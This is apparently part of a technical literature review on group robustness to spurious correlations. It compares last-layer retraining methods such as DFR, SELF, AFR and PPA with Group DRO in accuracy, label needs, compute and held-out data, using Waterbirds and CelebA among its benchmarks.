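*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) comes closest to a matched test. It applied both DFR and Group DRO to an already biased network, once with true group labels and once with inferred ones. The inferred labels came from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps of the image regions behind each prediction, without using language. The data were scarce and the validation set was as biased as the training set, conditions more realistic than those in Waterbirds.

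Their main conclusions about group labels apply to both methods. SpRAy performed poorly with complex features and very small minority groups, and the validation sets had too few minority examples for reliable tuning. That shortage would remain even if a vision-language model supplied better labels.

The other results on group-label errors can't be used to rank the methods, because they come from different datasets, patterns of error and ways of weighting the groups. With about 10% of the labels wrong, Group DRO on the whole network lost 3.2 points on Waterbirds. Last-layer subsampling lost 3.1 points on CelebA and 7.3 on MultiNLI. These figures give no reason to think that retraining the whole network is more sensitive to wrong group labels.

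The weighting may matter more than the number of layers retrained. Group DRO and POTER both trained whole networks under the same class-label errors, but their WGAs differed by 33 points at the highest error rate. RAD and kNN-RAD both retrained only the last layer, and label spreading made a 67-point difference. This is another reason to use the same loss for both methods in the direct comparison outlined earlier. That comparison would also need a reweighting set as biased as the training set, because the usual Waterbirds validation set would make last-layer retraining look robust however poor the labels were.

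## Can last-layer retraining work without group labels?

Last-layer retraining can work without group labels, but how well depends on the dataset. Balancing the classes is enough on Waterbirds and CivilComments. On CelebA and MultiNLI, it falls 6 to 13 points short of deep feature reweighting (DFR) with true group labels, though methods that use a classifier's predictions to find minority examples can close much of that gap. Language-inferred groups are therefore worth using only where they improve on these simpler methods, and the clearest improvement so far is on CelebA.

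### Balancing only the classes

Class-balanced last-layer retraining works like DFR but draws equally from each class instead of each group. This helps a minority group if its class is also rare. Blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA's validation set. If half of the examples drawn are blond, their share rises to 3.0%. That is still far below the 25% they would get with group balancing, because blond women outnumber them by 16 to one.

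LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tested this on four benchmarks, using half of each validation set to fit the last layer. The table also includes two versions of their own method, selective last-layer fine-tuning (SELF), explained below. The WGAs, in per cent, were:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
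|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM with balanced classes | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| New last layer, no balancing | 88.0 | 41.9 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| New last layer, balanced classes | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| SELF, early-stopped model | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| SELF, dropout | 92.3 | 85.7 | 69.9 | 68.7 |
| DFR with true groups | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

Class balancing matched DFR on Waterbirds, as expected, because the Waterbirds validation set is evenly split. CivilComments is a better test, and class balancing came within 1.4 points of DFR on it. Only 11% of its comments are toxic, but most of the toxic ones mention an identity, so balancing the classes nearly balances the groups too. MultiNLI's classes are already equal in size, so class balancing changes nothing.

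The reweighting set doesn't have to be perfectly balanced. LaBonte and colleagues started from a group-balanced set and replaced some of the worst group with other examples of the same class. On CelebA, one version had 23 blond men and 161 blond women instead of 92 of each. Averaged over the four datasets, retraining with a quarter of the usual number of worst-group examples still gave 67% of the improvement over ERM. Inferred groups could therefore help even if they only partly correct the imbalance.

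### Choosing examples by disagreement

SELF fine-tunes the last layer on a small set of examples that are likely to come from minority groups:

1. Train a network with ERM, and save an early copy as well as the final one.
2. Run both on the held-out examples and measure how much their predictions differ.
3. Pick the examples with the largest differences and ask an annotator for their class labels.
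4. Fine-tune the final network's last layer on these examples, balancing the classes.

The measure in step 2 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ_y p_y log(p_y / q_y)

where p_y and q_y are the probabilities that the two networks give to class y. If the final network gives a gull in a forest a 90% chance of being a waterbird and the early one gives it 20%, the divergence is 1.15. If the early one gives it 80%, the divergence is only 0.04. Since networks often learn the spurious feature first, their predictions should change most on minority examples. The dropout version doesn't need an early copy. It compares the final network with itself after randomly switching off some of the nodes in its last layer.

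The paper's headline gain of up to 12 points over class balancing comes from the dropout version on CelebA. The early-stopped version did better overall, gaining 10.2 points on CelebA and 6.0 on MultiNLI but losing 1.3 on CivilComments. It needed class labels for less than 3% of the held-out examples.

Disagreement may not explain all of the CelebA gain. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen examples reached 80.2%, 6.5 points above class-balanced retraining, although results varied widely between runs. On MultiNLI, the same method reached only 65.0%, so the choice of examples seems to matter more there.

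LaBonte and colleagues also tried choosing the examples that the final network misclassified. On MultiNLI, this worked better than choosing examples by disagreement with the early copy, at 72.2%, but on CivilComments it worked much worse, at 62.7%. They suggest that misclassified examples are often the hardest or noisiest, while those chosen by disagreement are uncertain.

### Weighting examples by the network's errors

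Just Train Twice (JTT), the whole-network method from the earlier comparisons, first trains a network for a limited time and collects the set E of training examples that this network misclassifies. It then trains again, minimising

λ Σ_{i in E} ℓᵢ + Σ_{i not in E} ℓᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and λ sets the extra weight on the mistakes. The length of the first run needs careful tuning. If it is too short, almost every example ends up in E, and if it is too long, almost none do.

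Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, avoid this problem by measuring errors on examples that are new to the network. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) trains a network with ERM on 80% of the training set, then fits the last layer on the other 20% with weights

μᵢ ∝ exp(−γ pᵢ) / n_y

Here pᵢ is the probability that the network gave the correct class, n_y is the number of held-out examples in that class, and γ controls how much extra weight an example gets when pᵢ is low. At γ = 0, the weights only balance the classes. At γ = 4.4, a gull in a forest with pᵢ = 0.1 gets 48 times the weight of a gull at sea with pᵢ = 0.98. On Waterbirds, this setting gave each of the four groups between 15% and 31% of the total weight. A penalty on moving far from the original last layer keeps the new one from losing too much accuracy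 on the majority groups.

Qiu and colleagues compared AFR mostly with published results. The WGAs, in per cent, were:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 | 4.4 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 | 52.3 |
| AFR | 90.4 | 82.0 | 73.4 | 68.7 | 56.0 |
| DFR with true groups | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 | 59.8 |

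AFR beat JTT on four of the five datasets while retraining only the last layer. The X-ray task is to detect pneumonia in images from two collections, and the spurious feature is the collection an image came from. Small differences between X-ray machines would be hard to describe to CLIP, but AFR doesn't require a description. However, the improvement came with a drop in mean accuracy from 95.3% to 70.1%.

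AFR fell furthest behind DFR on CelebA. The first network often misclassifies blond women as well as blond men, and because there are far more blond women, they receive most of the extra weight. A better weighting formula wouldn't solve this. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to find the most balanced weights it could from the first network's predictions and the class labels, but those weights didn't balance the groups either. With weights based on the true groups, retraining on the same held-out data reached about 86%. A gender label, even an inferred one, supplies the missing information.

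### Why retraining helps

LaBonte and colleagues also found a gain they couldn't explain. They trained a network on 95% of the training set and a new last layer on the other 5%, balancing the classes both times. On three of the four benchmarks, this beat class-balanced ERM on the whole training set by up to 17 points, although both parts had the same imbalance between groups and the researchers used no group labels, even for tuning.

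Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that neural collapse explained why retraining on held-out data helps. In neural collapse, the features of all the training examples in a class shrink towards the class average during long training. Majority examples dominate that average, so a last layer trained on collapsed features could be biased against the minority. Features of held-out examples don't collapse this way, so a new last layer fitted to them might find a boundary as far as possible from both classes, which can be more robust.

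They measured collapse with

NC₁ = (1/K) tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

where K is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of the features within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages, and † marks a pseudo-inverse. With a single feature, this is the variance within classes divided by the variance between them, and then by K. It reaches zero when the collapse is complete.

NC₁ didn't approach zero on any of the four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual training. The new last layer was still far from the maximum-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's accuracy was at best moderately correlated with its examples' distance from the boundary.

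Hill and colleagues may have measured collapse before pooling. They list 100,352 features for the ResNet-50, which is 49 × 2,048, the size of the unpooled feature maps. The last layer uses the 2,048 averages of those maps, which could collapse even if the maps still varied from place to place.

Hill and colleagues conclude that last-layer retraining works mainly because the held-out set has better group balance, and their evidence for this doesn't depend on this measurement. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the data that trained the network and the data that trained the last layer, and compared each result with ERM on all of the data. Retraining helped substantially only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it hurt when the balance was worse. The retrained model's WGA was close to that of a whole network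 trained with ERM at the same ratio.

This also accounts for most of the unexplained result. In the earlier experiments, LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes by sampling rare ones more often, which can make whole-network training unstable on CelebA and CivilComments. Training only a last layer on frozen features doesn't have this problem, so retraining was being compared with a weak baseline. Without class balancing, a new last layer did no better than ERM on any of the four datasets. AFR also improves the balance, by giving more weight to examples with high loss.

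In the master's thesis *Group Robustness under the Microscope*, Zhang (2025), one of Hill's co-authors, gives the same explanation and proposes a remedy for the instability. Discarding examples from the larger class can remove scarce minority examples, while oversampling or upweighting the smaller class often makes WGA collapse. Zhang's mixture balancing discards some examples and resamples the rest, and it improved WGA more consistently. Zhang also found that minority groups' features tend to vary more along their main direction than those of majority groups, which may make minority groups harder to classify.

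### Using text to expose the minority

Project-Probe-Aggregate (PPA), by Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, combines the search for mistakes with language. It describes the classes in words but not the spurious attribute. The feature extractor is CLIP's image encoder, which stays frozen:

1. Compute CLIP's text vectors for the class names, and remove their directions from the image features.
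2. Train a linear classifier on what remains, and split each class into the images it gets right and those it gets wrong.
3. Train another linear classifier on the original features to predict these inferred groups.
4. Add up the weights of the groups in each class, which gives one score per class.

If the rows of Z are the text vectors and I is the identity matrix, step 1 multiplies the features by

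Π = I − Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Z

Suppose the features were two numbers, one for the bird and one for the background, with a gull in a forest at (1, −3). If the class names point along (1, 0), the projection leaves (0, −3). The classifier in step 2 can then use only the forest, so it misclassifies the gull, and that error identifies the gull as a minority example. Real text vectors are unlikely to separate this cleanly, since "waterbird" may also point partly towards water.

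Step 3 corrects for group size by adding τ log β_g to each group's score during training, where β_g is the group's share of the data. With τ = 1, the correction is −4.6 for a group with 1% of the data and −0.4 for one with 70%, so the classifier must learn a higher score for the small group to compensate. PPA omits the correction at test time.

Zhu and colleagues' proof that this gives the lowest possible average error over the groups fails at its last step. The best classifier would add up the ratios P(g | x)/β_g within each class, while PPA in effect adds up their logarithms. If the ratios are 9 and 0.1 for one class and 2 and 2 for another, adding the ratios favours the first class, but adding their logarithms favours the second. The case for PPA therefore depends on its experiments.

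On the Waterbirds training set, PPA identified the worst group, waterbirds on land, with 80.4% recall and 44.3% precision, compared with 78.6% and 24.1% for JTT. PPA found 45 of the group's 56 images and JTT found 44, but PPA had about 57 false positives and JTT had about 139. Naming the background works even better, since the CLIP labels that Ghosal and Li tested had similar recall and about 72% precision.

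Zhu and colleagues also applied PPA to methods that train more weights. The WGAs below, in per cent, are for CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder:

| Weights trained | Groups | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | PPA | 84.3 | 91.1 | 90.8 |
| Two-layer network on frozen features | PPA | 83.4 | 90.4 | 90.1 |
| Text prompts | PPA | 83.0 | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| Adapters | PPA | 78.2 | 91.5 | 87.7 |
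| Whole network | PPA | 83.7 | 91.8 | 89.5 |
| Linear layer | Inferred without step 1 | 81.6 | 70.0 | 89.2 |
| Linear layer | True | 86.8 | 91.5 | 91.3 |

The linear layer has 4,096 weights during training, one for each of 1,024 features in each of four groups. The adapters, small networks added after CLIP's encoders, have about 524,000. Training more weights did not consistently help, and full fine-tuning stayed within 1.3 points of the linear layer on every dataset. This is the closest existing result to the comparison proposed earlier, although the groups come from a classifier's mistakes instead of named attributes. The paper gives few details of the full fine-tuning and no standard deviations. The result may also depend on CLIP's features, which CLIP learned from far more varied data than a biased training set.

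The last two rows show how much language contributes. Without the projection in step 1, WGA was 21.1 points lower on CelebA but only 2.7 lower on Waterbirds and 1.6 lower on MetaShift. True group labels improved on PPA by at most 2.5 points. These results and AFR's difficulties are good evidence that text is most useful on CelebA, where a classifier's ordinary mistakes don't single out the minority group.

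Comparisons with other methods are less reliable. In *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations*, You, Min and colleagues retrain CLIP's final projection layer, which maps the image encoder's output into CLIP's shared space. They collect the training images that an ERM-tuned version misclassifies, then move each image's features towards the centre of its class and away from other classes. With the ResNet-50, the method reached 76.9% on Waterbirds and 73.7% on CelebA, well below PPA. With a larger vision transformer, it reached 88.2% on Waterbirds, compared with 87.2% for PPA, and 84.8% on CelebA, compared with 90.4% for PPA.

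Both papers also include an earlier method that trains adapters. With a ResNet-50, it scored 83.7% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, but 69.9% and 64.0% in You and colleagues'. PPA beats it by around one point if we use the higher figures and by 14 to 27 points if we use the lower ones. Zhu and colleagues' comparison with B2T is also misleading, because the 61.7% they list for B2T on Waterbirds matches its result with better prompts alone, not its much higher result with Group DRO.

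### Where inferred groups still help

Language-inferred groups should help most when one group is rare within its class. On CelebA, SELF and RAD did about as well as group subsampling with 5% of the gender labels wrong. Gender labels therefore need to be more than roughly 95% accurate for group subsampling to outperform these methods, and CLIP's are only slightly more accurate than that. On MultiNLI, a simple word search can supply the labels instead.

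Named attributes should also help when there are several. JTT and PPA divide each class only into examples that a classifier gets right and examples it gets wrong. In UrbanCars, a car with an unusual background and a car beside an unusual object could both be misclassified, and the more common kind of mistake would then dominate retraining. If each attribute has a name, a method can balance them separately or fit a last layer for each, as LADDER does.

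Naming an attribute also lets someone judge whether it is really spurious. SELF can select mammograms without calcifications, but it can't name what they have in common, so a doctor can't check whether that attribute is spurious. PPA has a related limitation on medical images, since Zhu and colleagues warn that CLIP's text encoder may contain too little information about an illness to supply a useful class direction.

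Most of these methods still use true group labels for tuning. SELF, AFR, JTT and PPA all choose settings or stopping points by WGA on a validation set with true group labels. Recent work such as *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also relies on them. *ProME* trains a whole network without group labels, but then fits and selects its last layer on group-labelled validation data. In one comparison, changing how ProME inferred its training groups raised WGA from 69.0% to 78.9% before the last layer was refitted. Refitting with the validation labels then brought both versions to about 90%, which hid the difference.

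A few methods need no group labels at all. Class-balanced retraining worked with default settings on LaBonte and colleagues' split of the training data, and Holstege and colleagues' whitening method needs no group labels for fitting or validation. For the other methods, language-inferred groups could replace the true ones in the validation set, even if retraining used only the network's errors, but none of these papers tests that combination.

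## What does each cost in compute, labels and held-out data?

If a trained network already exists, fitting a new last layer takes minutes on one GPU, while a full search for good Group DRO settings can take days. If the network has to be trained first, the difference on CelebA shrinks to about eightfold, almost all of it from tuning. Inferring the groups can take longer than fitting the last layer. Last-layer retraining also needs held-out examples from every group, and there are very few from rare groups.

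### Weights and passes

For a two-class problem, a ResNet-50 has 23,512,130 parameters, of which 4,098 are in the last layer (2 × 2,048 weights and 2 biases). Last-layer retraining therefore trains about one in 5,700 of the network's parameters.

Computing time doesn't fall by the same factor, because every image still has to go through the frozen layers once. Last-layer retraining saves time because the frozen features never change, so a program can store them and reuse them for every fit. Full fine-tuning changes the features with each update, so every image has to go forwards and backwards through the network in every epoch (a full pass through the training set).

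CelebA shows how much this matters. *ExMap* (2024) lists 162,770 training images, 19,867 validation images and 19,962 test images. The estimates below leave out the test images, which both methods need equally, and rest on these assumptions:

- Group DRO trains for 50 epochs, as in the standard CelebA runs by Sagawa and colleagues. *Just Train Twice* (2021), the paper that introduced JTT, also allowed up to 50 epochs for every method on CelebA.
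- The search covers eight settings, as theirs did: two penalty strengths without a correction for group size, and a third with six values of C.
- Each Group DRO run checks the validation set after every epoch to choose a stopping point.
- The ERM network for DFR trains for 50 epochs without early stopping, as Kirichenko and colleagues trained theirs.
- A backward pass costs twice as much as a forward pass, so training on an image once costs as much as three forward passes.
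- The GPU manages 1,000 forward passes a second. This is a round number for illustration.

| Job | Images trained on, counting repeats | Forward passes only | Total cost in forward passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting validation features for DFR | 0 | 19,867 | 0.02 million | 20 seconds |
| ERM, 50 epochs | 8.1 million | 0 | 24.4 million | 6.8 hours |
| Group DRO, 1 epoch | 0.16 million | 0 | 0.5 million | 8 minutes |
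| Group DRO, 50 epochs | 8.1 million | 1.0 million | 25.4 million | 7.1 hours |
| Group DRO, eight settings | 65.1 million | 7.9 million | 203.3 million | 56 hours |

The full Group DRO search takes about 10,000 times as much compute as feature extraction alone, and about eight times as much as ERM plus feature extraction. A single 50-epoch run of Group DRO takes almost the same compute as ERM, since Sagawa and colleagues found that updating the group weights added less than 5% to the running time.

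Fitting the last layer adds very little compute. DFR needs seven fits to choose the penalty strength and ten for the final average. On CelebA, each final fit uses 728 images, four times the 182 blond men in the validation set. One gradient step on their saved features takes about 3 million multiplications, so a thousand steps take fewer than the roughly 4 billion needed to send a single image through a ResNet-50.

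Kirichenko and colleagues report that DFR took minutes on one GPU, even with the 1.2 million stylised ImageNet images. That time excludes extracting the features, which would take another 20 minutes at the assumed speed. The saved features would fill about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

More elaborate last-layer methods can also need little compute, for the same reason. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the saved features of a class-balanced training sample so that a last layer trained on them does better on the validation images with the highest loss. This requires differentiating through the last layer's training steps but not through the feature extractor, and the reported training time is a few minutes on one GPU.

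### When Group DRO is cheaper

Group DRO doesn't always need the full search. After one epoch with otherwise standard settings, it reached a WGA of 88.3% on CelebA, the same as DFR. Starting from ImageNet weights, that run would take 8 minutes at the assumed speed, while training the ERM network for DFR for 50 epochs would take almost seven hours. Someone without a trained classifier would finish sooner with Group DRO, provided they already knew the groups and knew that one epoch was enough. Fewer than 50 epochs might also be enough for ERM, which would narrow the gap.

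Inferring the groups can remove this advantage. B2T and LADDER look for attributes in a trained classifier's mistakes, so they require an ERM network regardless of which weights are retrained afterwards. You can skip ERM only if you can already name the attribute. With B2T, a full 50-epoch run of Group DRO follows the ERM run and roughly doubles the total training.

DFR also saves tuning time because it works well even on a poorly tuned network. Kirichenko and colleagues varied the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and data augmentation of the ERM network on Waterbirds. The network's WGA ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before DFR, but only from 88.0% to 93.1% after it. On CelebA, all four versions of the network had a WGA between 85.6% and 88.3% after DFR.

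### The cost of inferring groups

If the attribute already has a name, labelling with CLIP takes only one forward pass per image and a few more for the phrases. If the image encoder is about as fast as the classifier, labelling CelebA would take 20 seconds for the validation set and under three minutes for the training set.

Finding the attribute takes longer, because captioning models generate text one word at a time. Kim and colleagues timed five of them on an RTX 3090, a consumer GPU. The last two columns apply their timings to CelebA, where an ERM network with 94.9% average accuracy would misclassify about 1,000 validation images.

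| Captioning model | Seconds per image | 1,000 misclassified images | All 19,867 validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClipCap | 0.13 | 2 minutes | 43 minutes |
| BLIP | 0.20 | 3 minutes | 1.1 hours |
| CoCa | 0.34 | 6 minutes | 1.9 hours |
| BLIP-2 | 0.56 | 9 minutes | 3.1 hours |
| LLaVA | 1.90 | 32 minutes | 10.5 hours |

B2T captions only the misclassified images, so even LLaVA would need half an hour. LADDER draws its sentences from captions of the validation set, which BLIP would take over an hour to write. This captioning would take about 200 times as long as extracting the same images' features for DFR, but only 2% as long as the full Group DRO search. LADDER also runs the training images through both the classifier and CLIP to learn the map between them, which adds about five minutes at the assumed speed.

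Ghosh and colleagues put the total cost of LADDER's language model at about $28. Its input is only text, with a fixed number of sentences per class, so a dataset ten times as large would take ten times as long to caption but cost about the same for the language model. Using GPT-4o to write the captions improved WGA on photographs, but it would add a charge for every image.

### The cost of labels

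On CelebA, DFR needs 19,867 group labels, while Group DRO needs 182,637 because it also uses them for training. At five seconds per image, a person would take 28 hours to label the images for DFR and 254 hours for Group DRO. CLIP would take seconds for DFR and minutes for Group DRO, so inferring the labels removes most of DFR's advantage in labeling time.

Most methods use true labels for tuning, and these are harder to avoid. On CelebA, people would still need 28 hours to produce them for either last-layer retraining or full fine-tuning.

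DFR needs only those same labels. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has group-labelled data should use it to fit a better model, not only for tuning. A method that infers its training groups but tunes on true ones requires as much human labelling as DFR, so it should be compared with DFR trained on those true labels. Inferred groups save human work only if they also replace the true labels in tuning, or if the true-labelled set can be much smaller.

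### The cost of held-out data

Examples in the reweighting set can't also train the feature extractor, because the network would memorise them. This need for held-out data is easy to miss on benchmarks, which come with a separate validation set, often a large one. The standard split of MultiNLI puts about 90% of the examples in the training set and 5% in the public development set. Sagawa and colleagues reshuffled these into 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing, so that they could measure accuracy on rare groups. DFR's smallest MultiNLI group has 613 validation pairs under their split, but would have about 150 if validation were 5% of the data.

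The rarest group determines how much data to hold out. If its share of the data is π, a random sample needs about m/π examples to include m from that group. Blond men make up 0.85% of CelebA's training set, so a sample would need about 11,700 images, or 7% of the set, to include 100 of them. For Waterbirds, a sample would need about 8,600 images to include 100 waterbirds on land, but the training set has only 4,795. Inferred group labels can help find more of these rare images with less effort in a large unlabelled collection, but someone would still need to supply the class labels.

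The same shortage makes tuning noisy. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 182 blond men and an accuracy of 88%, that is 2.4 points, and it rises to 3.4 points on the half of the validation set that DFR uses for tuning. Differences of a point or two between settings are therefore mostly noise. The Group DRO search above has more chances than DFR to pick a setting that was merely lucky, because it chooses among 400 options (eight settings with 50 possible stopping points each) while DFR chooses among seven. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning becomes harder and noisier when the validation set is as skewed as the training set.

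A small reweighting set also limits how many layers are worth retraining. Kirichenko and colleagues reinitialised different parts of a ResNet-50 and trained them on balanced validation data. The weight counts below follow from the standard architecture:

| Layers retrained from scratch | Weights | WGA, Waterbirds | WGA, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 4,098 | 93.1 | 88.3 |
| Last two layers | 1.1 million | 93.1 | 87.2 |
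| Last residual block | 4.5 million | 90.7 | 83.0 |
| All layers | 23.5 million | 35.6 | 77.8 |

The result in the bottom row makes the problem look worse than it is, because that run also left out the ImageNet pretraining. Fine-tuning the whole network from the ImageNet weights came within about four points of DFR, but training more weights on so few images never improved the results.

### Adapters

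Adapters are small trainable parts added to a frozen network, and the compute needed to train them depends mostly on where they sit. The adapters that Zhu and colleagues tested have 128 times as many weights as the linear layer. But they come after CLIP's encoders, whose outputs never change, so those outputs can still be computed once and saved.

Prompt tuning trains fewer weights but takes more compute. It replaces the words around the class name with 16 trainable vectors for each group. With 512 numbers per vector and four groups, that makes 32,768 weights. Each update changes the input to CLIP's text encoder, so every training step must run forwards and backwards through that encoder. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend the linear layer over prompts because it takes less compute, and over adapters because it takes less storage.

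Low-rank adapters (LoRA) sit inside the network. Each one keeps a weight matrix frozen and adds to it the product of two thin trainable matrices. At rank 8, adapting a 768 × 768 matrix means training 8 × (768 + 768) = 12,288 weights instead of 589,824. Adapting two such matrices in each of the 12 blocks of a ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, would mean training about 295,000 weights, compared with roughly 86 million in the whole network.

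But LoRA changes the features at every step, so each image has to go through the network again in every epoch. Training can skip the gradients for the frozen weights but still has to backpropagate through the frozen layers. By the same count as before, each image would take about as much compute as two forward passes, instead of three for full fine-tuning. LoRA would therefore cut the compute for a 50-epoch run on CelebA by about a third, leaving it much closer to full fine-tuning than to DFR. None of the studies discussed here measured LoRA's running time or WGA with inferred groups, so its value as a compromise is untested.

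### Storing and running the result

Last-layer retraining also takes less storage, and possibly less compute, when one classifier needs correcting for several attributes. At four bytes per parameter, a ResNet-50 takes up 94 megabytes and a two-class last layer 16 kilobytes. LADDER fits one last layer per attribute on a shared feature extractor, so ten attributes would add 164 kilobytes. Ten separately retrained networks would take up 940 megabytes, and choosing among their predictions could mean running each image through all ten.

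LADDER also has to choose a last layer for each image, but this needs neither captions nor CLIP once training is over. The attribute score given earlier, (W e(x) + b) · t, can be rewritten as

e(x) · (Wᵀt) + b · t

Wᵀt and b · t are the same for every image, so a program can compute them in advance and store 2,049 numbers per attribute. Classifying an image then takes one pass through the ResNet-50, plus a few thousand multiplications per attribute.
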